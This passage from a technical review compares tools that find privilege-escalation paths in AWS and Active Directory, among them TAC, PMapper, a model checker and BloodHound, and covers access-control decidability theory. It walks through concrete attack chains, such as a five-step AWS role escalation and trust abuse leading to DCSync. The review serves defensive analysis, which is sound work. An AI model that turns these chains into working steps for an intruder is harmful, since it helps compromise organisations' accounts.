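TAC then applies Perm 3, which lets the attacker assume Role 1 and so enables the flow from Role 1 to the machine. TAC spreads permissions again, and the machine gains Perm 1 and Perm 2. Since Perm 1 is the target, TAC reports an escalation. In a longer attack, the new permissions would enable further flows, and TAC would repeat both steps. In general, TAC reports an escalation if the attacker can gain the target permission by using a series of permissions, each already available when it is used.

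Hu and Wang say that this example faithfully models the breach, in which the attacker went from one role to a second. *SkyEye* (Nguyen, Ho and To, 2025) describes a simpler attack, in which a misconfigured web application firewall exposed the credentials of a virtual machine's role and the attacker used them to retrieve about 106 million customer records. If that is right, the role could read the data from the start, so a list of its permissions would have shown the danger and TAC would have had no escalation to find.

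### What the tests found

Hu and Wang thought that the 31 accounts in IAM Vulnerable, which average two entities each, were too simple, so they had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, write 2,500 larger ones, which they named TAC-Bench. The model described a realistic organization, such as a hospital or a bank, then wrote an AWS configuration for it with a weakness modelled on documented attacks, and listed each step of the escalation. Hu and Wang checked every configuration by hand. The accounts average 137 entities, compared with 204 in the two real accounts, which came from a cloud security startup.

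They kept 500 of these synthetic accounts for testing. The table shows how many escalations each tool missed when it had access to the full configuration.

| Tool | Missed in 500 synthetic accounts | Missed in 31 public accounts | Missed in 2 real accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 2 |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 2 |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 2 |

The older tools' results on the public accounts match Bishop Fox's 2021 counts. TAC was also fast enough for routine use, finishing within 40 seconds on the larger of the two real accounts, which had 251 entities and 2,826 permissions.

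Hu and Wang also built a detector for customers who do not want to hand over their whole configuration. The customer chooses which entities to disclose. The detector then queries whether a particular entity has a particular permission, and the customer can decline to answer. A neural network, trained on the other 2,000 synthetic accounts, picks each query to reveal an escalation as soon as possible. The detector missed 57% of the synthetic escalations with ten queries and 27% with 100, about as many as Cloudsplaining missed with full access. A clean result is weak evidence that no path exists, since a path may run through something the customer did not disclose.

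### Does a miss rate of zero show complete coverage?

Hu and Wang describe TAC's coverage as comprehensive. The tests could have disproved this only by including escalations that the templates might have missed, and most of the test accounts were unlikely to include any. Hu and Wang drew on AWS's documentation and four earlier works on escalation to develop their five categories. These works included Gietzen's list of 21 methods and Kleijn's guide to carrying them out. They gave the language model the same four works and all 31 tasks from IAM Vulnerable as a basis for the synthetic accounts.

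The synthetic tests therefore measure how well a tool finds known techniques in a large and cluttered account. This is useful to measure, and the older tools did worse at it. But the tests give little evidence about whether a tool can find techniques that nobody has published. The synthetic accounts may even contain some. If the language model accidentally created an extra escalation that neither the authors nor TAC recognized, the test would not count it as a miss.

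The two real accounts are better evidence because no language model wrote them to match known attacks. But a detector that missed half of all such escalations would still have a one-in-four chance of finding both. The comparison with other tools is also less informative than it looks, because Pacu and Cloudsplaining do not follow chains. Each account had an escalation of at least five steps, so these tools could have failed even with a rule for every step.

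PMapper does follow chains, so its two misses need another explanation. It may have lacked a rule for one of the steps. The type of search could also have mattered, because PMapper's standard escalation search looks for routes to an administrator, while the tests were about one target permission.

The paper's definition of an escalation is also a problem because it excludes any technique without a template. An account has an escalation if and only if the attacker can gain the target permission by enabling flows, and the templates determine which flows exist. If a technique has no template, TAC would discard the permission behind it before the search began, unless that permission was the target or appeared in another template.

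The definition also covers only permissions that the attacker gains. TAC would therefore not report an outsider who can run a Lambda function that deletes a database but cannot use the function's role. Even a perfect set of templates would omit part of an account's reachable authority.

A stronger test would use techniques that others discovered after Hu and Wang finished the templates. Art's techniques from June 2026 would work for any version of TAC completed before then. If the templates already covered most of them, that would be good evidence that a systematic review can anticipate attacks.

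### Is every reported path real?

Hu and Wang also say that TAC is precise "by construction", meaning every escalation it reports corresponds to a concrete path. This holds for the graph, but a path in the graph works in AWS only if the flows match what AWS allows. The paper's definitions leave two gaps.

First, in TAC, one permission is enough to enable a flow. Passing a role to a new Lambda function requires two permissions, so TAC would need some equivalent of BloodHound's composite edges. Otherwise, it could report an escalation for a developer who can create functions but has no PassRole permission.

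Second, the formula only adds permissions, whereas AWS policies can also deny them, and a denial takes precedence. An employee whose account is explicitly denied access to the payroll files could attach a new policy that allows access and still be refused. TAC's program may handle both problems in ways the definitions do not show.

Hu and Wang did not measure false positives because, they said, all the tools in their experiments were precise. But Bishop Fox had found that Pacu and Cloudsplaining, for example, ignored limits on which resources a permission covers. They could warn that a user could rewrite an access policy even if the only policy the user could rewrite did not apply to that user, directly or indirectly. Some of the detections credited to these tools in larger accounts may therefore have been correct by chance.

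### The conflict over what PMapper covers

According to the paper's table of the categories each tool covers, PMapper covers part of permission request and permission inheritance but nothing in delegation, code execution or credential takeover. This conflicts with Bishop Fox's 2021 results.

Bishop Fox recorded that PMapper detected the creation of an access key for another user, which is Hu and Wang's example of credential takeover, and changes to a Lambda function's code, their example of code execution. By Hu and Wang's definitions, 13 of PMapper's 22 detections fall into the three categories it supposedly lacks. Two involve another user's login, three involve running code on an existing resource, and eight involve passing a role to a new resource.

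NCC Group, the security company that publishes PMapper, describes the same abilities. Its *Tool Release Principal Mapper v1.1.0 Update* lists built-in checks for Lambda functions with excessive permissions and for escalation through Systems Manager, a service that can run commands on virtual machines. Its *Releases* mentions a fix in version 1.1.3 for access through existing Lambda functions. A later version improved the checks for users' passwords and for updating CloudFormation stacks, which is Hu and Wang's example of delegation.

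The table also conflicts with the paper's own results. Only 11 of the 31 public techniques belong to the two categories listed in the table as partly covered by PMapper. If the table were right, PMapper would have missed at least 20 of the 31, or 65%, but Hu and Wang found that it missed 29%.

The synthetic results raise the same difficulty, since PMapper found 88% of those escalations. If it covered only two categories, at least 88% of the synthetic accounts must have had an escalation that used those two alone. The test would then provide little evidence about the other three categories, which contain 198 of the 219 templates. An error in the table is more likely.

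PMapper's graph has nodes only for users and roles, so an attack through a Lambda function appears as a single edge from the developer to the function's role. The rule that draws this edge does take the function into account, but the graph doesn't show it. This may be why Hu and Wang mistakenly say that PMapper models only how users and roles log in as one another.

TAC probably covers more operations than PMapper, but PMapper's gaps are particular techniques within each category. An organization that believed the table might waste time manually checking for attacks that PMapper already reports.

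### What reading the documentation can and cannot find

If Pacu has no rule for an operation, someone may have judged the operation harmless, or nobody may have examined it. A full review of the operations rules out the second explanation. If the reviewers were right about every operation, and permissions could spread only in the ways the documentation describes, a clean result would put an upper limit on the permissions an attacker could gain. No list of known attacks can establish that limit.

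Judging every operation correctly is hard. A reviewer who wrongly dismissed one operation in a thousand would leave out 14 of the 14,000. Hu and Wang describe their review without giving an error rate. A second team could estimate one by independently reviewing a sample of the operations and comparing results.

Documentation also describes how a service is supposed to work, but attacks often depend on what it actually does. Gordon discovered BadSuccessor by noticing that a new account's login ticket listed another account's groups. A description of the right to create objects would have given a reader little reason to expect this. If an AWS service has a similar flaw, an experiment in a test account might reveal it, but reading about the service's operations will not.

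Other attacks depend on what a customer has stored. SpecterOps describes a typical AWS path that starts with a low-privilege user who can update a Lambda function. The attacker gains the function's role, uses it to send a command to a virtual machine, and reads an "external ID" from Parameter Store, a service that stores settings. Some roles require this value from callers in other accounts, so the attacker can use it to assume a role in the next account.

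AWS's documentation can show how to read a setting, but not whether a particular company's setting contains something an attacker needs. A template that treated every readable setting as a route to more permissions would produce many false paths, while leaving the step out would miss the path that SpecterOps describes. According to SpecterOps, each call to AWS's policy simulator evaluates one action by one principal in one account, so the simulator can confirm that the attacker may read the setting but not what permissions the attacker could gain from it.

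Customers' own programs cause a similar problem. AWS documents the operation that runs a Lambda function, but the customer decides what the function does. Two companies could grant the same permission to run a function, but at one of them the function might create an administrator account for anyone who runs it.

Hu and Wang acknowledge that TAC's miss rate of zero depends on its 219 templates and that new AWS services may create new kinds of flow. They say the method is easy to extend by reviewing the operations AWS has added and writing any new templates, without changing the detection program. This is an advantage because the reviewer has a definite list to work through and does not need to wait for a published attack.

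It still leaves a delay between a service's launch and its review, and someone has to keep doing the work. The paper's references date the AWS list to 2023. If Hu and Wang worked from that edition, the templates cover none of the operations AWS has introduced since, even though the paper was revised in 2026.

A review limited to new operations could also miss changes to old ones. With BadSuccessor, a new type of account made the right to create objects far more powerful without changing the right's name. Similarly, AWS could add an option that lets an existing operation pass a role to a service, and the operation would not appear among the additions. To catch such a change, a reviewer would have to compare the old and new documentation for existing operations too.

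## Does a formal proof of safety avoid the problem?

A mathematical proof of safety shows only that no attack exists in a model, which is a description of the system written in logic. The model contains only the actions that its authors formalized. If they left out an action that attackers can use, the account may still be open to attack even if the proof is correct.

Some formal tools for AWS have a narrower scope, covering permission rather than reachable authority. Amazon's Zelkova translates access policies into logical formulas and can check, for example, whether a policy makes a storage bucket public. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) also describes a newer tool that covers several types of policy, and notes that these tools determine which permissions the policies grant.

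*Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) models how an attacker's actions change an AWS account. Model checking explores every state a model can reach. It can return either a trace listing the steps of an attack or a proof that no attack exists in the model.

### How the model checker works

The model has four parts, all written as formulas over variables that are either true or false.

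| Part | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Organization state | The users, roles, policies and other resources as they stand at one step |
| Attacker state | The attacker's current request, and the principals whose credentials the attacker holds |
| Policy evaluation | AWS's rules for allowing or refusing a request |
| Action semantics | How each action changes the two states |

Shevrin and Margalit simplify wherever the details do not affect an attack. They don't store a role's name as text, for example, but record which of the name patterns in the account's policies it matches. They also reduce each policy p to three conditions: original, updated or deleted. An attacker who can rewrite a policy will presumably make it allow everything, so the new text does not matter. This gives two short formulas:

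Allow(p) = ¬deleted(p) ∧ (updated(p) ∨ a(p))

Deny(p) = ¬deleted(p) ∧ ¬updated(p) ∧ d(p)

Here a(p) means that the original policy allows the request, and d(p) means that the policy denies it. For most requests within one account, AWS requires at least one relevant policy to allow the request and none to deny it.

Bounded model checking then looks for attacks of increasing length. For length k, it builds this formula:

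I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ B(sₖ)

I describes the account's starting state, T links each state to the next through an action that AWS would allow, and B means the attacker has reached the target. A SAT solver looks for values that make the whole formula true. If it finds some, they give the attack step by step. If none exist, the checker moves on to k + 1.

This procedure alone can never rule out a longer attack, but a technique called k-induction can. If the checker finds no attack of up to k steps, and also proves that any k safe steps in a row must lead to another safe step, then step k + 1 is safe, so step k + 2 is safe, and so on.

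### An administrator who cannot change their own role

Shevrin and Margalit give an example with one role and one storage bucket. The role, dept2/Admin, may perform any role-related action on roles whose names begin with "dept2/", except on itself. The bucket, named "classified", has a policy that lets roles whose names begin with "dept1/" read its contents and denies everyone else. An attacker who has stolen the credentials of dept2/Admin can still read the bucket in five steps.

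| Step | What the attacker does | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creates a new role whose name begins with "dept2/" | The new role exists |
| 2 | Writes a policy for the new role | The role's policy is "updated", so it allows everything |
| 3 | Assumes the new role | The attacker's list of credentials includes it |
| 4 | Deletes the bucket's policy | The bucket's policy is "deleted", so it denies nothing |
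| 5 | Reads the bucket | The attacker reaches the target |

The rule against changing dept2/Admin works as written, and the attacker never breaks it. The solver finds no attack of length one to four, then finds this one at length five.

A graph built from the snapshot has no node for the new role because the role does not exist yet. A graph tool could find the attack only if someone had written a rule that treats the ability to create a role and grant it permissions as a way to gain more permissions. The model checker needs no rule for this combination, but it needs a correct description of each of the five actions.

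### How it performed on a bank-sized account structure

Shevrin and Margalit tested the checker on data from a large financial institution with nearly 100 AWS accounts. They first added weaknesses to the data and measured how long the checker, running on a laptop, took to find them. In single accounts with 200 to 700 resources, it found attacks of one to five steps in 4 to 38 seconds. They then tested a two-step attack that crossed from one account to another.

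| Accounts searched | Seconds to find the attack |
|---|---|
| 5 | 26 |
| 10 | 63 |
| 20 | 84 |
| 40 | 149 |
| 80 | 389 |

These accounts averaged about 200 resources each. Only the five-account search took under a minute, although the paper's abstract gives that time for tens of accounts. Still, six and a half minutes for 80 accounts is practical for routine use. The true-or-false encoding made this speed possible. When Shevrin and Margalit had the solver treat names as text, it found none of the five-step attacks within 20 minutes.

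In a second test, the institution's security team ran the checker on real configurations not yet in production. The team asked 141 questions, such as whether an attacker could read the objects in a particular bucket. The checker found at least one route for 99 of them. About 60% of the routes had a single step, and some of those belonged to people who were supposed to have access. Only two routes had five steps. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing.

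One finding came from a policy that someone had apparently copied from another account without changing the account number. As a result, the policy denied certain actions to a role in the original account but not to the role of the same name in the new one. A person reading the policy could easily miss this, but the checker evaluates the full identifier.

For the other 42 questions, the checker found no attack of up to ten steps. These results are not proofs of safety, which Shevrin and Margalit leave to future work. They left k-induction out of their program to concentrate on finding attacks. They report that the target really was unreachable in all 42 cases, but do not explain how they established this.

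### What a proof would cover

Adding k-induction would rule out longer attacks in the model, but it would not add any missing actions. Shevrin and Margalit acknowledge that there may always be exploits that nobody has formalized or even discovered, and that the checker cannot produce a trace that uses them.

Shevrin and Margalit's appendix lists 60 actions that an attacker can use to make progress, out of the more than 14,000 operations that Hu and Wang later reviewed. These actions either change access policies directly or appear in one of the 21 known escalation methods that Gietzen lists.

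They write that they formalized all the actions in Gietzen's methods, but two seem to be missing from the appendix. One creates an access key for another user, and the other updates an existing development server in Glue. The program may still include them.

If the model leaves out an action that grants access, the checker could prove something false about AWS. Suppose Dana's only permission is to create access keys for Erin, an administrator, and the account has no virtual machines. If the model skips key creation because it does not recognize the action, Dana can do nothing in the model. A checker with k-induction could then correctly prove that Dana never gains administrator access in the model, even though in AWS Dana could create a key and log in as Erin.

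Hu and Wang also found gaps in the model. According to their comparison, it partly covers four of their five categories of escalation and completely misses the fifth, permission delegation. The claim about delegation is doubtful, because the appendix includes updating a CloudFormation stack, which is Hu and Wang's example of delegation. Hu and Wang could not test the checker because Shevrin and Margalit had not published it.

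A proof about the model would carry over to AWS if the model let the attacker do at least everything that AWS does. Several of the simplifications meet this standard:

- An attacker who can rewrite a policy gets every permission the policy could grant.
- If a policy allows an action only from certain network addresses, the attacker always has the right address.
- If a policy denies an action from certain addresses, the attacker always has a different one.
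- The attacker can log in to any virtual machine at any time.

These assumptions can cause false alarms but cannot hide an attack. Skipping unknown actions can hide one, because it leaves out actions the real attacker can take. The model also allows only a fixed number of new resources and stolen credentials, so it could miss an attack that needs more. Shevrin and Margalit describe the model as neither complete nor sound, meaning it can miss real attacks and report false ones.

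Someone could instead assume that every unknown action gives the attacker full control. A proof would then hold despite the gaps in the list. But almost every real account can perform some action outside the 60, so the checker would report nearly all accounts as unsafe. This approach is practical only for an account with so few permissions that a reviewer can examine them all.

### When gaining one permission costs another

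The model checker handles permissions that an attacker can lose better than plain graph search does. An attack model is monotonic if nothing the attacker does prevents them from doing something else. Graph search normally assumes this, since a node stays reachable once reached. AWS permissions are not monotonic, because a single policy can allow some actions and deny others.

Suppose Priya has PassRole for an administrator role but cannot start virtual machines. She can attach a policy to her own account. The policy allows her to start virtual machines but denies her PassRole. A search that only adds permissions, as TAC's formula does, would report that she has both permissions and can start a machine with the administrator role. That path is false because she never has both permissions at once.

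The same assumption can hide a real path. Omar has two policies. The first lets him read ten storage buckets but forbids him to assume role R, and the second allows him to assume R. He can also detach policies from his own account. The denial takes precedence in the snapshot, so a graph tool draws no edge from Omar to R. If Omar detaches the first policy, he loses access to the buckets but can assume R.

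Attackers can face this kind of trade-off in practice. AWS keeps at most five versions of a policy, so an attacker who wants to add a more permissive version may first have to delete an old one. Shevrin and Margalit include the deletion in their model for this reason.

The checker handles these cases because it records the full state after every step, including which policies the attacker has removed. This makes the search much larger. If the attacker can only gain permissions, a search only has to track those gained so far, but when permissions can also disappear, the order of the steps matters and there may be many more combinations to check.

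### Can an algorithm always decide whether an account is safe?

A checker like this one can in principle finish its search because its model has a finite number of states. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can settle the question for access control in general.

An access matrix is a table of a system's permissions. It has a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A protection system consists of a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands that change the table.

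A command first tests whether certain rights are present. If they are, it carries out a fixed series of operations, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, this command lets a file's owner share it:

if own is in (owner, file), then enter read into (friend, file)

A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that did not contain it. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Leaks are often harmless, because sharing a file counts as one. To get a useful answer, Harrison and colleagues suggest first removing from the table anyone the owner trusts not to pass the right on.

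The main theorem of "Protection in Operating Systems" is that no algorithm can decide, for every protection system, starting table and right, whether the table is safe for that right. The proof uses the Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will ever reach its final state.

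Harrison and colleagues showed how to simulate any Turing machine with an access matrix. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, the rights record the symbols and the machine's current state, and each move of the machine becomes a command. A particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could decide safety in every case could therefore also decide, for every Turing machine, whether it reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

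Restricting the question to one set of commands does not always help. Harrison and colleagues showed that, for at least one protection system, no algorithm can decide for every starting table whether it is safe.

The theorem does not rule out a proof for a particular account, or for a simpler class of systems. If no command can create subjects or objects, only finitely many tables are possible, so an algorithm can always decide whether a table is safe. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, which probably means the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the table. Shevrin and Margalit's model also has a finite number of states, because the number of new resources is fixed.

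Harrison and colleagues also proved that safety is decidable if every command performs only one operation. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that this proof wrongly assumes deletions never matter. Under the original definition, a subject regaining a right it had lost counts as a leak, so a leak can require a deletion. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and both the result and the main theorem stand.

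Even where no algorithm can always decide whether a system is safe, trying longer and longer sequences of commands will eventually reveal a leak if one exists. If the system is safe, the search may never stop. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes practical search methods that rely on this difference. Bounded model checking without k-induction can likewise find an attack but cannot establish that there is none.

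### Take-grant systems

Also in 1976, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in which an algorithm can decide safety quickly. The take-grant model represents permissions as a graph whose edges carry rights. It has four rules:

- **Take:** if Ann has the take right over Ben, she can take any right that Ben has.
- **Grant:** if Ann has the grant right over Ben, she can give him any right that she has.
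- **Create:** Ann can create a new subject or object and give herself any rights over it.
- **Remove:** Ann can give up rights that she has.

Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, states exactly when rights can spread. In a graph that contains only subjects, p can obtain a right over q if and only if p already has the right, or a chain of take and grant edges connects p to a subject that has it. The direction of the edges in the chain does not matter. Graphs with passive objects, such as files, need further conditions on direction. An algorithm can decide either case in time proportional to the number of vertices and edges.

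It may seem surprising that direction does not matter. Suppose Ann has the grant right over Cal, and Cal can read the payroll file. The edge seems to let Ann give rights to Cal but not receive any. A four-step exchange based on one of Snyder's examples gets around this:

1. Ann creates a folder and gives herself take and grant rights over it.
2. Ann gives Cal the grant right over the folder.
3. Cal grants the folder the right to read payroll.
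4. Ann takes that right from the folder.

This requires Cal's help, which the basic test assumes. Snyder also gives a test for theft, in which nobody who already has the right may hand it over directly.

The algorithm finishes even though subjects can create any number of new objects. Frank and Bishop (1996), in *Extending The Take-Grant Protection System*, show that each subject needs to create only one, because a second would add nothing. They also explain that no rule depends on the absence of a right, so giving up a right never makes another step possible. Take-grant systems are therefore monotonic in the way that matters for the search. AWS accounts are not, since removing a denial can make another step possible, and Omar's attack depends on doing so.

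Both results assume a fixed set of rules. Harrison and colleagues include the commands in the definition of a protection system, so adding a command creates a different system. Snyder presents take-grant as the study of one particular set of rules. If safety is decidable, an algorithm can always finish with the right answer about those rules, but the rules may still not describe the software that a company actually runs.

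BadSuccessor shows the difference. Before the patch, a company's first Windows Server 2025 domain controller in effect added this command to its Active Directory:

if create is in (user, organizational unit), then enter control into (user, any account)

A proof of safety from 2022 would have covered only the old set of commands.

Researchers also had to add rules to the take-grant model. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Alice copies the password file to a mailbox that Bob reads. If nobody has take or grant rights, the four original rules correctly show that Bob can never obtain the right to read the file, but he can still learn everything in it.

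In *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, the computer scientist Matt Bishop uses a second set of rules to cover such cases. Under one of them, if one person can write to a place and another can read from it, information can pass from the first to the second. With these rules, the same graph shows that the file's contents can reach Bob. Bishop notes that other rules for information flow are possible.

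## How do new edge types enter the tools, and why are some left out on purpose?

A safety proof assumes a set of rules that somebody has to choose. For BloodHound, SpecterOps' researchers have made most of these choices. They have left out some rules on purpose, usually because the resulting edges would be wrong too often.

### From three edge types to more than 130

In 2016, BloodHound had nodes for users, computers and groups, and edges for group membership, logon sessions and local administrator rights. Robbins attributes much of its early success to how well these few types connected. For example, a user might belong to a group that administers a computer where a member of a more powerful group is logged on. Paths built from such links crossed several computers and domains.

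BloodHound added edges for Active Directory's access control entries in 2017 and for Azure in 2020. By 2025, it had over 30 node types and more than 130 edge types, according to SpecterOps' *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025). SpecterOps says the graph has grown because researchers keep discovering new techniques and there are decades of older ones to add.

The lists in SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* are slightly shorter.

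| System | Traversable | Non-traversable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Directory | 53 | 28 | 81 |
| Azure and Entra | 37 | 7 | 44 |
| Both | 90 | 35 | 125 |

These counts are approximate because the lists contain errors. The lists include ProtectAdminGroups, an edge that SpecterOps added in version 8.3.0, but still show Contains, ManageCA and ManageCertificates as non-traversable. All three became traversable before that version.

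Adding just one or two edge types can make a big difference. At first, BloodHound's Azure and Entra nodes formed a separate graph, with no edges to Active Directory. But many organizations synchronize accounts between Active Directory and Entra, so an attacker with someone's Active Directory password can often log in to that person's Entra account. SpecterOps added one edge type for this and another for the opposite direction, which works if Entra copies password changes back to Active Directory.

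SpecterOps reports that some environments with no known path to domain administration "suddenly had many", but does not say how many environments were affected. Some paths went from one forest through Entra into another forest that synchronized with the same Entra directory. SpecterOps concluded that each new platform it adds should have at least one edge to a platform already in the graph.

### What a new edge type requires

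A rule writer needs a technique that works and a full list of its preconditions. For example, SpecterOps' *jamf_ScriptsNonTraversable* explains that a script in Jamf, a system for managing Apple devices, does not run until someone sets up a policy to run it. The right to edit scripts is therefore not enough on its own to run code on a company's Macs, so BloodHound records that right but does not let the path search follow it.

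The collector must also be able to obtain the relevant facts. Robbins explains that BloodHound has no node for Windows login tokens because a program can read a token's permissions only on the computer that holds it, and SharpHound works remotely.

If a tool cannot collect the data, its designers can make an assumption. SharpHound could not collect firewall rules, so BloodHound's remote-login edges assume that no firewall blocks the connection. The designers had seen hundreds of corporate networks, few of which restricted traffic between their own computers. They did not need such an assumption for ESC1, because an ordinary account can read the necessary settings.

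Robbins distinguishes possible configurations from common ones. A good model should cover common configurations, such as certificate authorities arranged in several tiers, but can leave out rare ones, such as entries that deny access. Robbins warns that designers should study real networks carefully to decide what is common. Even so, an assumption that holds on most networks may be wrong on the one an analyst is examining.

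Every object also needs a unique identifier, or edges may attach to the wrong node. BloodHound used to identify objects by names such as "DOMAIN ADMINS@CONTOSO.COM", which are not always unique. It now uses security identifiers for most Active Directory principals.

A new edge must run in the direction of the attack, and the designer has to choose where it ends. For ESC1, Robbins explains that an edge from Alice to every user could have added millions of edges to the database, so the designers chose a single edge to the forest root domain.

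In version 5.9.0, SpecterOps redesigned the Azure edges for adding secrets to applications after their number had grown sharply. If 50 administrators can each add a secret to 4,000 applications, drawing every edge separately takes 200,000 edges.

Finally, the designer decides whether the path search may follow the edge. Designers sometimes exclude an edge because it would only duplicate a path. On GitHub, a team's maintainer can add new members to the team. SpecterOps' *GH_AddMember* describes the edge for this permission as non-traversable because maintainers already have the team's access to code through another edge. The decision can also vary within one edge type. SpecterOps lets searches follow GH_MemberOf from a team role to a team, but not from one ordinary team to another.

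### The change to domain trusts

The way SpecterOps handles trusts between domains shows how these decisions affect false positives and false negatives. A trust lets accounts from one domain log in to another. For example, if a manufacturer's domain trusts a supplier's domain, but not the other way round, the supplier's staff can log in to the manufacturer's systems. By default, they get only the limited access that any logged-in user has.

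BloodHound used to draw a traversable TrustedBy edge from the supplier's domain to the manufacturer's, so a search treated control of the first as control of the second. According to SpecterOps' *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2025), this made sense at first because the only well-known attack on trusts worked in that direction. In that attack, someone who controls the trusted domain adds a privileged account's security identifier to a login request, and the other domain treats them as that account.

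An attacker can move between domains in the same forest in several ways. Administrators can block forged identifiers, but they rarely do, and this does not stop attacks through the configuration that all the forest's domains share. Between forests, Windows blocks the attack by default. The TrustedBy edge did not distinguish between the two cases, so it produced false paths wherever two forests had a securely configured trust.

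BloodHound 7.4.0 replaced TrustedBy with four edges in May 2025, and SpecterOps explained the change in June.

| Edge | When BloodHound draws it | Can the search follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| SameForestTrust | The domains are in the same forest | Yes |
| CrossForestTrust | The domains are in different forests | No |
| SpoofSIDHistory | A trust between forests has weak filtering of identifiers | Yes |
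| AbuseTGTDelegation | A trust between forests lets reusable login tickets cross | Yes |

If the manufacturer and supplier have separate forests and default settings, the old path from the supplier to the manufacturer disappears, but a SpoofSIDHistory edge preserves a path in that direction if the manufacturer has weakened its filtering.

AbuseTGTDelegation can add a path in the opposite direction. Some servers, including domain controllers by default, receive a copy of the login ticket of anyone who connects, so that they can act on that user's behalf. If the trust lets tickets cross, an attacker who controls the manufacturer's domain can make one of the supplier's domain controllers connect, take its ticket and use it to run DCSync against the supplier. TrustedBy could not represent this attack on a one-way trust because that edge pointed the other way.

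Version 7.5 added another edge from the manufacturer's side, HasTrustKeys. To make the trust work, Windows creates an account in the supplier's domain, and the manufacturer's domain holds its key. An attacker who takes over the manufacturer's domain can use that account to log in to the supplier's domain, even though the supplier's domain does not trust the manufacturer's. The account has few privileges, but SpecterOps says they are often enough to begin escalating further.

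#### What the new edges need, and what they omit

The new rules removed false paths and added real ones, but they need more data than TrustedBy did. Each domain stores its own copy of the trust's settings, and the copies can differ. In the example, the manufacturer's copy controls identifier filtering, while the supplier's copy controls whether tickets can cross the trust. BloodHound records each setting only if it has data from the side that controls it, so an analyst who scans only the manufacturer's domain cannot tell whether AbuseTGTDelegation applies.

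In one test, SpecterOps found that a standard Microsoft command for listing trusts showed ticket delegation as disabled when it was enabled. The underlying directory attribute had the correct value.

SpecterOps also left out two restrictions on purpose. One is selective authentication, which lets administrators choose which outside accounts may log in to which computers. BloodHound does not model it because it would be hard to represent usefully and seems to be rare.

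It also ignores limits on chains of trusts. Forests A and C do not necessarily trust each other just because each has a mutual trust with forest B. To apply this limit, the search would have to allow or forbid the same edge depending on where the path began. SpecterOps adds that attackers can often get around the limit, for example by first taking over an account in B. Both omissions can produce false paths but do not hide real ones.

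SpecterOps tries to avoid traversable edges that work only some of the time. This makes reported paths more reliable, but if a tool cannot determine when an attack will work, leaving out the edge also hides the cases where the attack does work.

Some tools let users choose how to handle uncertain edges. MSSQLHound, a collector for Microsoft's SQL Server databases, labels some edges as "possible", and its documentation on pkg.go.dev describes an option that makes them non-traversable. A defender who must justify every repair might use this option, while a penetration tester with time to try uncertain routes might not. BloodHound Enterprise has a setting that, according to SpecterOps, adds a condition to remote-desktop edges to avoid false findings on systems that use Citrix.

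### Letting users add their own edges

Some edges are correct only in certain organizations. For example, some companies have a web portal where managers can reset their staff's passwords. Active Directory records who manages whom, but without such a portal, that relationship gives managers no control over their staff's accounts. A built-in edge from managers to their staff would therefore create many false paths.

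OpenGraph, introduced in BloodHound 8.0, lets users add such edges by uploading a file of nodes and edges. SiliconANGLE's *SpecterOps expands identity threat visibility with BloodHound v8.0 update* (2025) reported the release on 29 July 2025. Before OpenGraph, each new attack path needed significant work on BloodHound's own code, according to SpecterOps (2025). Now each edge needs only a start, an end and a type name. Martin Sohn's ManagerOfHound uses OpenGraph to add "ManagerOf" edges for companies with a password portal.

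Since March 2026, SpecterOps's OpenGraph has also been able to match an edge to its endpoints by a shared attribute, such as an email address, user name or hostname. This makes it easier to connect systems that use different internal identifiers for the same person. However, Robbins lists all three as poor identifiers for nodes, so a careless match could connect the wrong accounts.

SpecterOps has used OpenGraph to expand its own coverage. In March 2026, it announced BloodHound Enterprise extensions for Okta, GitHub and, through Jamf, Macs. Okta is a service that employees use to log in to many other applications. A user with no special rights in Okta may be an administrator in one of those applications, so SpecterOps advises analysts to consider the user's rights in both. It says its research on Okta attack paths is ongoing.

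SpecterOps' *BloodHound 9.0* (2026) introduced OpenHound, a common framework for writing collectors, and a page for managing extensions. In July, BloodHound Enterprise added support for AWS and for the identities of AI agents in Entra, according to Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security*.

### A path through a database and a device manager

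NetSPI's *ADPathFinder* describes a tool that searches BloodHound's graph for paths across several systems. Its example path starts with J.REPORTER, an Active Directory user with a database login, and ends with control of a site in SCCM, Microsoft's system for managing an organization's computers. The domain is called training.local, so the example probably comes from a lab rather than a customer's network.

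| Step | What the attacker does | Collector that supplies the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logs in to a database server as J.REPORTER | MSSQLHound |
| 2 | Switches to another database login, ReportSvc | MSSQLHound |
| 3 | Connects to the server lab-sql01 as ReportSvc | MSSQLHound |
| 4 | Uses that server's link to a second database server, where the link has administrator rights | MSSQLHound |
| 5 | Runs commands on the computer that hosts the second database | MSSQLHound |
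| 6 | Uses that computer's permissions to control the SCCM site | ConfigManBearPig |

SharpHound supplies the Active Directory data, including the user where the path begins. An analyst who loads only this data will not see the path because the graph has no database logins or SCCM permissions. Adding MSSQLHound's data reveals the first five steps, but they end at what may look like an ordinary database server. With SharpHound and ConfigManBearPig but not MSSQLHound, the analyst can see that this server controls the SCCM site, but not that J.REPORTER can reach it. The analyst needs all three datasets to see the whole path.

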